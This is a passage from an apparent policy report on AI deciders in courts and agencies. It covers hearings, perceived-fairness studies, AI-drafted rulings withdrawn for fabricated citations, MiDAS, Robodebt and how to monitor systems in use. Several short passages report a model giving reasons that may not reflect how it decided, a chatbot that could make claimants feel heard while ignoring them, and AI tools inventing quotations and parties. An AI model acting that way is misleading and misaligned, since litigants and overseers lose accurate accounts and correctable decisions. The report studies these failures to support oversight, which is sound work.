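The reasons are a weaker safeguard. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the war-crimes appeal as a legal realist would, it still upheld the conviction every time, but now gave policy arguments for doing so. An observer who read only those arguments might believe that policy had decided the case. Human reasons can mislead in the same way, since none of the judges mentioned sympathy. But outsiders could rerun an AI's case with a different defendant and see whether the outcome changed. The hearing would be open only in form unless the court gave them access to the system.

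Publicity is also meant to hold someone to account. Observers can criticise a human judge by name, and she may care about her reputation. Criticism of an AI judge has to reach the government that bought the system and the people who built it. Salmon expects public hearings to keep them accountable, but this works only if the public knows who they are and they have to respond to criticism.

Much of the argument from public hearings also applies to human deciders. A human who decides from documents leaves the public with nothing to watch, although publishing the decision and its reasons partly makes up for this. The objection to Salmon's portal is therefore mainly an objection to deciding without a hearing. Someone who opposes AI judges even in an open hearing needs a different argument, for instance that a machine cannot be a competent and independent tribunal, or that a person is entitled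 to a human being's attention.

### Which cases suit an AI decider?

Supporters usually start with small disputes between two parties where all the evidence is in documents. One supporter, writing for the American Arbitration Association, gives two reasons. The AI would not have to judge the credibility of live witnesses, and courts have long queues of simple cases waiting for a human decision. A quick AI decision could help people in those queues, provided they choose it and evidence shows that it gets the right result.

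Sceptics reply that deciding a case involves more than matching law to facts on paper. In Quinn Emanuel's summary of their view, it takes human judgment to decide which evidence matters, whom to believe and what outcome would be just. Posner and Saran take a middle position. They would consider AI for low-stakes disputes where the rules are mechanical and people broadly agree that they should be mechanical, provided human judges can review the results. German law sets a similar limit. Outside tax and some other special fields, a federal agency may fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion.

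People who watch a witness detect lies only slightly better than chance, so an AI loses little by not seeing the homeowner's face. This weakens the argument about credibility. The AI loses more because nobody asks her what she said on the telephone or why she let the builder carry on. That is a reason to include questions in the procedure, whether a person or an AI decides. A case decided only on documents isn't necessarily simple, because two written statements can contradict each other as flatly as two witnesses can.

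Whether a case is suitable for an AI depends on the people involved as well as the dispute. A construction company with a lawyer can put its whole case in writing, but Brockie, the prisoner who sent nothing to the Parole Board, could not. A language model would have had no more information about him than the human who read his file.

Consent may also mean less as these systems spread. Bloomberg Government reports that the American Arbitration Association expects its AI arbitrator to expand into consumer and employment disputes. Parties can agree to the procedure in advance, so an employee or customer may consent by signing a standard contract without reading the clause. In these cases, the association could require people to choose again after the dispute has begun, when they know what is at stake and whether they need to be heard in person.

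## Do people see video hearings and AI decisions as fair?

People who have taken part in remote hearings mostly rate them about as fair as hearings in person, although early results from a randomised trial in Utah suggest otherwise. When people imagine an AI judge, they rate it as somewhat less fair than a human one. None of these studies involved a real case that an AI had decided.

### What people say after a remote hearing

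The largest of these surveys comes from HMCTS, the courts agency for England and Wales. *Evaluation of remote hearings during the COVID 19 pandemic* (Clark, 2021) reports answers from 4,808 members of the public who attended hearings between May and October 2020, 3,334 of them remotely and 1,474 in person.

| | Remote | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the experience overall | 63% | 56% |
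| Able to express their views | 62% | 55% |
| Felt that their views were considered | 61% | 56% |
| Found it easy to communicate with their lawyer, if they had one | 46% | 57% |

The two groups did not differ in their views on fairness. But this is limited evidence about video, because 68% of the remote group had taken part by telephone. People on video were more likely than people on the telephone to say they had received a fair hearing (69% versus 63%).

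Some people had a much worse experience of remote hearings than average. About one in five people who attended remotely had technical problems, and 65% of them could follow what was happening, compared with 85% of those whose connection worked. Among people who attended remotely without an interpreter or disability adjustment they had asked for, 39% could follow the hearing and 26% felt that their views counted. Clark could not include immigration and asylum tribunals, where many people need interpreters, because the courts lacked postal addresses for those involved.

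Judges were less positive about remote hearings than the public. Of the judges and magistrates who answered a separate survey, 47% thought remote hearings gave people less opportunity to be heard, but members of the public felt heard slightly more often when they attended remotely. The two groups answered different questions at different times, so the figures are not directly comparable, but judges may be wrong when they think someone feels unheard.

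For *Accessing Justice with Zoom* (2023), Quintanilla, Hugenberg and colleagues surveyed people by text message and email shortly after civil hearings in Indiana in 2022. They analysed answers from 1,878 people without lawyers in eviction, debt, small claims and family cases, of whom 563 had attended remotely, by video or telephone, and 1,315 in person. The researchers asked which way of attending people had preferred before the hearing and which they would prefer next time.

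Among people who attended in person, 88% said they had wanted to do so, and 75% would choose it again. Among those who attended remotely, 74% said they had wanted to do so, and 74% would choose it again. Most people in each group preferred the format they had just experienced, but some of those who had gone to the courthouse now wanted to try a remote hearing. Other researchers often oversimplify these results by citing them as evidence that people without lawyers prefer remote hearings. People also answered both questions after the hearing, so they were reporting their earlier preference from memory.

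People also rated six statements about the judge, such as "The judge treated me with respect." Defendants' ratings averaged 4.75 in person and 4.87 remotely, while plaintiffs' averaged 4.99 and 4.89. The gap between the two sides almost closed in remote hearings, though this change could be due to chance. Defendants rated the whole process significantly better when they attended remotely. Convenience is one likely reason, since 78% of remote defendants called the experience convenient, compared with 60% of those who went to court. Quintanilla and his team had expected remote hearings to seem less fair, so their expectations don't explain these results.

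Rural litigants, however, seem to prefer appearing in person. *Litigant Empowerment Through Choice?* (LaGratta, Danser and Greiner, 2024) reports that Statz (2022) found an overwhelming preference for it in *It Is Here We Are Loved*. LaGratta's consultancy had found a similar preference in rural courts but not in urban ones. People in rural areas often have the longest journeys to court, so convenience can't be all that matters to them. LaGratta, Danser and Greiner suggest that rural litigants may value "active judging", in which the judge helps people without lawyers through the process. If so, they might accept a remote hearing that offered the same help.

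### Why satisfaction is hard to interpret

The English comparison mixes very different cases. In benefits appeals, 96% of people attended remotely, while in magistrates' courts 91% attended in person. Suppose that 70% of people in benefits appeals and 45% of criminal defendants are satisfied, however they attend. If benefits appeals made up 80% of remote hearings and 20% of in-person ones, with criminal cases making up the rest, 65% of remote participants would be satisfied, compared with 50% of in-person participants. Remote hearings would appear to raise satisfaction by 15 points even though the format had no effect.

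Comparing people within one type of tribunal removes this problem. Clark gives such figures for two types, and remote hearings still did better in both. In employment tribunals, 75% of remote participants felt they had received a fair hearing, compared with 57% of those who attended in person. In tribunals on special educational needs, the figures were 80% and 68%. However, judges who could choose the format considered how vulnerable the people were and how long and complex the hearing would be, so the in-person hearings may have been the harder ones. In 2020, people may also have been grateful to stay at home for their health.

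People are probably also happier with a hearing when they get the format they wanted. In Indiana, about a quarter of remote participants had wanted to go to the courthouse, while 12% of in-person participants had wanted to attend remotely. If a court let everyone choose, both formats could get high ratings, but the court could not conclude from them that either format would suit people who had no choice.

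Case outcomes also affect people's ratings, even when researchers ask only about the procedure. Quintanilla and colleagues examined the court files for 389 of the eviction cases. Judges ordered evictions in 66% of the cases heard in person and 44% of those heard remotely. Settlements followed 22% of remote hearings and 4% of in-person hearings. Some courts had used separate video rooms to offer tenants mediation and brief legal advice during the hearing. A tenant who settles and keeps her home will probably think better of the court, but she may have settled because of the mediation rather than the video link. A court that held video hearings without offering mediation might not get the same ratings.

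Perceived fairness also depends on the judge. People interviewed for the English evaluation tied fairness more to having a chance to speak than to the format. They did better when the judge began by introducing everyone and explaining when each person could talk. Researchers at the University of Helsinki note that Sweden's courts have had a strategy for respectful and clear treatment of the public since 2010. They warn that limited eye contact and even small delays on a video link can make people seem distant or disengaged. A judge can offset some of this by explaining a pause or saying who will speak next, so a survey of remote hearings partly measures how well the judges run them.

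### A randomised trial in Utah

A court in Salt Lake County has come closer to isolating the effect of the format by assigning custody and divorce cases to remote or in-person hearings according to their case numbers, which neither the parties nor the staff could manipulate. Most parties had no lawyer. Halfway through the study, LaGratta and colleagues reported that 84% of in-person participants answered favourably when asked, "Did the court treat you fairly today?", compared with 65% of remote participants.

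About 60 people in each group answered, so the 19-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 34 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true difference could be small.

Random assignment also doesn't ensure that the in-person and remote participants who answered the survey were comparable, and about 20% answered. People in the courtroom used a tablet at the back of the room, while remote participants received an email afterwards. People still in the courtroom may answer more politely than people at home, which would make in-person hearings look fairer. It would be better to text everyone the survey a day later.

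The written comments suggest that at least part of the difference is real. Remote participants complained more than others about not being heard. One said the commissioner, the court official who ran the hearings, asks open questions and then "acts like I spoke out of turn." Another waited on the line for more than an hour and a half without knowing what was going on. A court could fix both problems without giving up remote hearings.

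Of the remote participants, 44% would have preferred to attend in person, and 41% of the in-person participants would have preferred to attend remotely. This court had moved its usual procedure online, while some Indiana courts had redesigned theirs, which may help explain why people in the two places reacted so differently.

### The gap between human and AI judges

The best-known evidence on whether people see AI judges as fair comes from two experiments with hypothetical cases. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) recruited 1,710 Americans in September 2020 and 5,086 in March 2021. Both samples matched the US population on age, gender, race and politics.

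Each participant in the first experiment read one of three stories in which a man called John Smith lost his case. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asked for bail after the police found marijuana in his car. In the third, he had pleaded guilty to manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery, and he faced five to fifteen years in prison.

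The researchers randomly varied three things:

- The decision-maker was a human or an algorithm.
- John either had a hearing or did not. With an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed what he said.
- The decision was either easy to interpret or not. If it was, it followed a flowchart, and anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered.

Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.31.

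The second experiment used only the bail story and produced similar results, with a gap of 0.58 points. These averages follow from the regression coefficients that Chen and colleagues report:

| | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision hard to interpret | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision easy to interpret | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing raised the AI judge's fairness rating by 0.23 points and the human judge's by 0.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. An AI judge that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored about as well as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who did both still scored higher than the AI, but many human officials decide without a hearing, so comparing them with an AI that holds one is realistic.

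Participants' ratings depended more on the case than on whether a human or an AI decided it. Human judges averaged 3.59 in the camera dispute and 4.97 in the manslaughter case, a difference more than twice the gap between humans and AI. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which decided the camera dispute. Participants may also have thought that John deserved his refund but not a lighter sentence. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly reflected their view of the result, as real litigants' ratings probably do.

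The experiment was too small to show whether people object to AI more when the stakes are higher. The gap was larger in the manslaughter case (0.56 points) than in the camera dispute (0.35), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### What explains the gap?

An obvious explanation for the gap in perceived fairness is that a machine cannot listen or understand. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment how accurate the judge's decisions were, whether the judge had considered all the facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to make his case. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these beliefs explained. If beliefs about accuracy explained all of it, people who thought the human and the AI equally accurate would also rate them equally fair.

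Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for only 2%. These four factors leave about 30% of the gap unexplained. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap could shrink or even reverse if algorithms prove more accurate than judges.

The order of the questions weakens this conclusion. Participants rated fairness first and accuracy later, so someone who had just called the AI unfair may have rated its accuracy lower to be consistent. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis depends on a strong assumption they cannot check. They had also told all participants that the judge, human or machine, predicted risk "to a very high degree of accuracy." If participants still thought the AI was less accurate, publishing good test results may not quickly persuade the public that it is accurate.

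Voice may also matter more than the 2% figure suggests. Participants had to guess how a fictional man felt and had nothing of their own to say to the judge. A real defendant who knows the record contains someone else's conviction has a stronger reason to want to speak.

### Attitudes since the arrival of language models

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments before ChatGPT, when most people had never had a conversation with an AI. People can now more easily imagine an AI holding a hearing, but AI decisions that follow a flowchart are harder to find, because a language model writes fluent reasons that may not show how it reached its answer. The experiments tested whether people could trace the decision, not whether they liked its written reasons, so the gain of about 0.3 points may not carry over to current systems. The gain from a hearing may not carry over fully either, because participants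 read that the algorithm could use the hearing to assess John's credibility and emotions, which no software can do reliably from a face or voice.

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 survey of 488 people in Germany, who read about a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Both sides take advice from an AI but fail to agree. They go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the benefits of using AI in this way outweighed the risks.

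The average was 3.28, slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint. The average for the advice was almost the same (3.29), although replacing a judge seems a much bigger step. Respondents may have pictured the AI proposing a settlement that the parties could refuse, since the researchers use "mediation" for both binding and non-binding outcomes. The researchers also did not ask about a human judge in the same dispute, so the result cannot show whether the gap that Chen and colleagues found has narrowed.

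In their own words, respondents most often worried that the AI would make mistakes, which fits the American finding about accuracy. But their second most common worry was the lack of a human element, such as empathy or an understanding of the particular case. One wrote that a judge "has seen other cases and might act differently." When people can raise their own concerns instead of rating a list, the human element seems to matter more than the mediation analysis implies. The main benefits respondents saw were saving time and money, and few expected better or more neutral decisions.

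People who thought AI was generally fair were more willing to accept its use in court. Surprisingly, their opinion of the German legal system made no measurable difference. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that trust in an institution can stand in for trust in the AI it uses. Perhaps trust in courts has opposite effects, leading some people to expect a good court to use AI well and others to see no reason to replace its judges. All the factors that Kieslich and colleagues measured, including age, education and politics, together explained only about 11% of the variation between people.

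The wording of a survey question also affects the answer. Kieslich and colleagues cite another German survey, from 2025, in which people rated 71 uses of AI and saw deciding legal cases as risky and of little benefit to society. "Deciding legal cases" may make people think of a murder trial, while a tenant's dispute with a landlord sounds more manageable. Biały and colleagues found that, across fields, people support AI that adds to human abilities more than AI that replaces human judgement. A government that wants to know whether the public will accept an AI tool therefore has to describe that tool and say what a person will still do.

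### Experience and imagination

The surveys of remote hearings and the studies of AI judges have opposite strengths. Survey respondents had real cases and knew how the judge had treated them, but the courts seldom assigned the hearing format at random. Chen's participants were randomly assigned a judge, so the choice of judge caused the difference in their ratings. However, they were onlookers with nothing at stake, and they never saw John win.

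Experience may change people's opinions. Among Indiana plaintiffs still waiting for a result, 74% of those who had attended remotely expected to win, compared with 88% of those who had attended in person. But among plaintiffs whose cases were over, 88% of the remote group felt they had won, compared with 85% of the in-person group. These were different people with different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people expect an unfamiliar format to hurt their chances more than it does. People may also be too pessimistic about AI judges, or they may find them worse than they expected.

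Surveys of participants also miss people who stayed away. About 10% of the people contacted in Indiana completed the survey, and those without a working telephone or email address could not take it. A survey sent only to people who complete an AI procedure would leave out those who gave up halfway, as many detained immigrants seem to have done before their video hearings. Surveys of the general public do include people who would avoid an AI judge.

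A better study would randomly assign small claims to a human or an AI working from the same documents, using only cases in which both sides had agreed to accept either. The researchers would ask each side about fairness before the result and again afterwards. The first answer would show what people thought of the procedure, and the change would show how much winning or losing affected their opinion. The researchers should also ask people who declined to take part why they did so, because those who agree to an AI decision probably trust AI more than most people do.

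### From perceived fairness to legitimacy

Procedural justice research links perceived fairness only to empirical legitimacy, meaning whether people believe an authority is entitled to decide. High fairness ratings for an AI judge would therefore not show that it is actually entitled to decide.

A court can raise its fairness ratings without improving its decisions. In the American experiments, John's hearing made the procedure seem fairer even though it never changed the result. Chen and colleagues recognise the danger and imagine long hearings that have no effect on the machine's decision, or soothing explanations that are untrue. A chatbot could easily make claimants feel heard by thanking them for their patience and repeating their points back to them, even if nothing they typed reached the part of the system that decides.

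People may also distrust a sound procedure because it is unfamiliar. Participants rated the algorithm as less fair even though they had read that it was highly accurate.

Suppose an agency tries two systems on 1,000 similar claims each. The first is a friendly chatbot and wrongly refuses 80 claimants. The second uses a plain form and wrongly refuses 40. If 75% of claimants call the first system fair and 65% call the second fair, choosing the higher-rated system means wrongly refusing 40 more people per 1,000. Few of those people will report the mistake in a survey, because they have no way to know their refusal was wrong.

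Researchers at the University of Helsinki argue that the rule of law now includes how fair the process feels to the people in it. This is persuasive if it means that a court must actually listen and explain. If the feeling alone were enough, a court could meet the standard just by being more polite, and would fail it whenever an unreasonable litigant felt badly treated.

### Why perceptions still matter

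The usual reason for caring about perceived fairness is that people who feel fairly treated are more likely to obey. LaGratta and her co-authors say that litigants who feel this way more often comply with court orders voluntarily and come to their next hearing. Voluntary compliance matters a great deal in family courts, because they can't supervise every parent who has agreed to hand over a child on Sunday evening.

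The Utah trial is a rough test of this argument and so far gives it little support. Remote participants rated their treatment as less fair, but both groups missed a similar share of hearings, about 30% for the people who had brought the case and 37% or 38% for the other side. LaGratta and colleagues also saw little difference in how soon people returned to court to have an order enforced or changed. These are interim figures, and a request for enforcement is only an indirect sign that somebody disobeyed. Perhaps it takes years of disappointing hearings to change behaviour much. It would still be a mistake to assume that a drop in fairness ratings will produce a matching drop in compliance.

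The value of compliance also depends on whether the decision is correct. A friendly AI that persuades a tenant to accept an eviction ruling saves everyone an appeal if the ruling is right, but if it is wrong, she loses her home without objecting.

A stronger practical reason is that people can refuse to use a procedure they distrust. They may drop a claim, settle for less or never bring the case. Uptake of the AI arbitrator, which needs both sides' consent, was slow at first. Remote hearings may instead attract people, since a quarter of those who had been to an Indiana courthouse in person wanted to attend remotely next time. Stated preferences are weak evidence of what people will do, so courts should also count how many people choose each option when they have a real choice.

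Some reasons to care whether people see a hearing as fair do not depend on how they behave afterwards. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues quote, argues that law respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present." If that is right, a court should care whether people could present their view, even if they would obey its decision anyway. It should also ask them whether they could, because they know things about the hearing that the judge does not.

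Asking litigants specific questions is more useful than asking them to rate fairness overall. A litigant can say reliably whether she had a chance to answer the other side's main point, whether the AI's summary left out something she had told it, and whether she knows what happens next. Her answers depend less on whether she won than an overall rating would. The court can also use them to see what to change, as with the people in England who could not follow their remote hearings because nobody had arranged the help they had asked for.

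## How do courts and agencies find out that a system is making errors?

A litigant can point out that an AI's summary left out her main piece of evidence, but she has no way of knowing if the court has gone from releasing 60% of defendants to releasing 55%. Someone has to count outcomes across many cases to notice that change, and courts often don't assign anyone to do this.

### Errors in one file and errors across many

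An individual error is a mistake that a careful reader can find in a single case, such as an invented citation or a conviction that belongs to someone else. A systematic error pushes many decisions in the same direction, and each may look reasonable on its own. If a court's release rate falls from 60% to 55%, 450 of every 1,000 defendants stay in jail instead of 400. The case files don't show which 50 would otherwise have been released.

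Appeals and complaints deal with one case at a time, so they are suited to finding individual errors. A court that reviews bail asks whether the judge could reasonably have set that amount, and the range of reasonable amounts is wide. If a judge who used to set bail at $40,000 for a certain kind of burglary now sets it at $60,000, both amounts may be within that range, and every appeal could fail even though bail has risen by half.

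Appeals also happen only when someone has a reason to object. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, describes an automated system that rated disabilities for the US Veterans Administration and awarded considerably more than human raters would have approved. Veterans were unlikely to appeal awards that were too high, and staff overrode only 2% of the system's 1.4 million ratings.

### Two withdrawn rulings

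In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that staff had used AI to prepare. Both rulings contained individual errors, which the defendants' lawyers found.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion misquoted the defendants, attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and stated that courts had refused to dismiss certain cases when they had dismissed them. Defence lawyers wrote to the judge on 22 July, and he withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that his chambers had published an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks.

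In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order on 20 July temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who appear nowhere in the case. After the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the order with a backdated corrected version, removed the original from the public docket and called the mistakes clerical. He explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order only after the committee's chairman asked for an explanation.

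The lawyers quickly found that the rulings were wrong, but their checks didn't show why. The checks also depended on each side having a lawyer who read the ruling closely. This safeguard is missing when a litigant has no lawyer, and it may be weaker when lawyers also rely on AI. In June 2026, a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

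Both judges have since tightened their procedures. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. On 22 October 2026, an appeals court threw out a later order by Wingate blocking the same Mississippi law and gave the case to another judge. Robinson (2026) writes in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate's orders had also cited a case that does not exist.

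Nobody has an official count of such incidents across the federal courts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it does not systematically track even the cases in which judges have taken action over AI in lawyers' filings.

### What a trial in Chicago would have cost

Cook County did not plan an evaluation when it switched to video bail hearings. Diamond and colleagues measured the rise in bail only after a lawsuit that began seven years after the switch. The county could have tested video in a few weeks by randomly assigning hearings to be held by video or in person.

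Suppose it had wanted to know whether video reduced the share of defendants who were released. Before such a trial, researchers choose the smallest change they want to be able to detect, here a fall from 60% to 55%. They also choose two error rates. At the 5% significance level, a trial of a harmless procedure will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. With 80% power, the trial will detect a real fall of that size 80% of the time. The number of hearings needed in each format is then:

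n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.55:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

For the trial, the county would have needed about 3,060 hearings, or about 25 court days at about 125 hearings a day. The extra cost would have been small because the court had already been holding live hearings in the same building for several months, and its clerk already recorded every bail decision.

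The county was going to put almost all defendants on video even without an experiment, and it didn't know whether video was harmful. This weakens the objection some people have to experimenting on defendants. An experiment would have exposed about 1,530 people to video before anyone looked at the results, whereas the county used video for more than nine years.

The figure of 25 days assumes that each hearing is independent of the others. Hearings on the same day share a judge, lawyers and equipment, so their outcomes tend to be alike. If the court assigned whole days to one format, a run of strict judges on video days could look like an effect of video. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of hearings by the design effect:

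design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of hearings in each cluster, and each cluster is one day. The correlation ρ would be 0 if hearings on the same day were no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all had the same outcome. Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. With m = 125 and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 2.24, so the trial would need about 55 court days.

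Assigning each judge to only one format would be worse. With a correlation of ρ = 0.01 among each judge's cases, even thousands of hearings before one judge would provide no more information than 100 independent hearings. The county would need at least 16 judges for each format, and Diamond and colleagues mention only about half a dozen setting bail around the city before the hearings moved to one building. Randomly assigning individual hearings avoids most of the problem because strict and lenient judges then hear cases in both formats.

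Small changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 59% would require about 37,800 hearings in each format, or about 600 court days. A court therefore has to decide how large a change it is willing to miss.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to automatically accuse people of fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and a federal court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But its failures are relevant to AI because they show how long an agency can keep using a system after people have noticed it is faulty.

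The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the rules MiDAS followed. When an employer's wage report did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. It had no means of determining intent, but it classified the case as deliberate fraud if no answer arrived within 10 days, or 14 days by post. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the person also said that the mistake was unintentional.

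Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The following May, the system posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She was no longer claiming benefits and sometimes deleted the agency's emails, and she did not reply. A year later she owed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. The agency could collect such debts by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

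The agency also spread people's wages evenly over each quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Her pay averaged $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so she seemed to have hidden income in weeks when she had earned nothing. When the agency reviewed cases that staff had worked on, averaging was the reason for 72% of the first 6,872 reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

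The full results of its review are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes roughly 44,000 reversals. The 93% error rate often given in news reports predates the full review. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The penalties were still wrong because they depended on intent.

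A human check does little good if the person applies the same faulty rule as the computer. In this case, involving a person reduced the errors but left a great many, partly because staff used the computer's decision rules, including the rule that silence meant fraud.

Judges who heard individual appeals noticed the errors early. On 29 April 2014, Judge Winston Wheaton cleared a landscaping worker and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS, which had not accounted for a report the worker had filed. Other judges found that the system could not read scanned documents or some older records, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. But each decision corrected only one case, and the agency continued the automatic findings for another 15 months.

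The results of appeals were an accurate warning about Michigan's automated unemployment claims system as a whole. The state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Yet appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Because of faulty notices, many people learned of the accusation after the 30-day deadline. Calling the agency was little help, since a 2016 audit found that 89% of calls went unanswered, as BridgeDetroit reports. People who did appeal faced a queue, which reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

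The agency also had reasons not to examine the system too closely. Charette reports that the agency's income from fraud cases rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. According to the Detroit Free Press article *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*, managers complained about judges who criticised the system, and one judge said he had been banned from hearing fraud cases.

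Outsiders drew attention to the problem by looking at the overall numbers. In 2015 Steve Gray, who ran a free legal clinic at the University of Michigan, and a colleague wrote to the US Department of Labor that the state was accusing people of fraud at an unprecedented rate. Their letter led to federal and state reviews, but a court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024 (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

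### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with the annual income in their tax records. It then assumed that they had earned that income evenly over the year.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then stopped work and claimed benefits from January. The government would average her pay over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, get A$1,000 a fortnight, and demand repayment for months in which she had no job. An expert who advised the public inquiry into the scheme points out in The Conversation that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

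The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Robodebt Royal Commission concluded in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

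Here too, people reviewing individual cases found the fault years before the scheme ended. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government kept using averaging against everyone else. Officials ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal, and the government rejected a parliamentary group's recommendation to halt it. The scheme also continued after several oversight bodies examined it. The inquiry criticised two of them, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The scheme ended in the same year that the Federal Court ruled it unlawful.

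In both countries, people who decided individual cases identified the problem, but nobody was then required to stop the system. Better detection alone would therefore not have been enough. An agency also needs a rule requiring a review of every similar case after a certain number of reversals for the same reason.

### When everyone relies on the same model

Judges make mistakes too, but different judges tend to make different ones, so several people can check a decision better than one. Suppose three appeal judges each overlook a certain kind of evidence 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

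Now suppose all three judges rely on the same AI summary, which leaves out the evidence in 5% of cases. The summary omits the evidence only a quarter as often as any one judge would miss it, yet the panel misses it about six times as often as before. Statisticians call such errors correlated, meaning that when one check fails, the others tend to fail too. Similarly, if both sides' lawyers and the judge used the same model to look for weaknesses in a case, they could all miss the same ones.

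Differences between judges also make errors easier to notice. If a court assigns cases at random and one judge jails twice as many people as her colleagues, the court can see that something needs explaining. If every court adopts the same model and it is too strict, comparing courts will not reveal the error.

Human decisions are not fully independent. Judges have similar legal training, all of Chicago's bail judges looked at the same poor-quality screens, and Michigan's investigators followed the same rules as the computer.

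Using one model everywhere also makes errors easier to correct once someone has identified the fault. An agency can fix the system, run every old case through the new version and list the decisions that change. When Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, they stopped statewide.

How easily an agency can repair errors depends on its records. MiDAS marked each automatic step with the word "batch", so people could tell which decisions the computer had made. But the agency had lost some data when it moved to the new system, and in 2015 it could not reconstruct an earlier decision for an appeal hearing. Its review of the fraud findings took until August 2017. An agency that uses a language model should keep the documents and instructions the model received, its output and the exact version used. Without them, nobody can rerun a case to find out what went wrong.

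### Monitoring a system in use

Suppose a benefits agency with 40 offices wants an AI to draft decisions for its officials. It could give the system to ten randomly chosen offices first and add ten more every three months. If refusals rise in each group of offices soon after they get the system, but not in the offices still waiting, the system is the likely cause. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that measuring the effect of AI advice requires a comparison with people deciding alone. Once every office uses the system, the agency can no longer make that comparison. It should therefore keep deciding a small random share of cases, perhaps 5%, without AI advice, much as the researchers in Dane County withheld the risk score from some hearings.

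The agency should count refusals, abandoned claims and successful appeals separately for each group of people who might fare differently, such as those who need an interpreter. Such groups are often small, so differences in their results take longer to detect. If 10% of Chicago's defendants had needed an interpreter, an experiment able to detect a five-percentage-point fall in their release rate would have taken about 250 court days, instead of the 25 needed for all defendants. For a small group, the agency may have to combine results from many offices or accept that it can detect only large effects.

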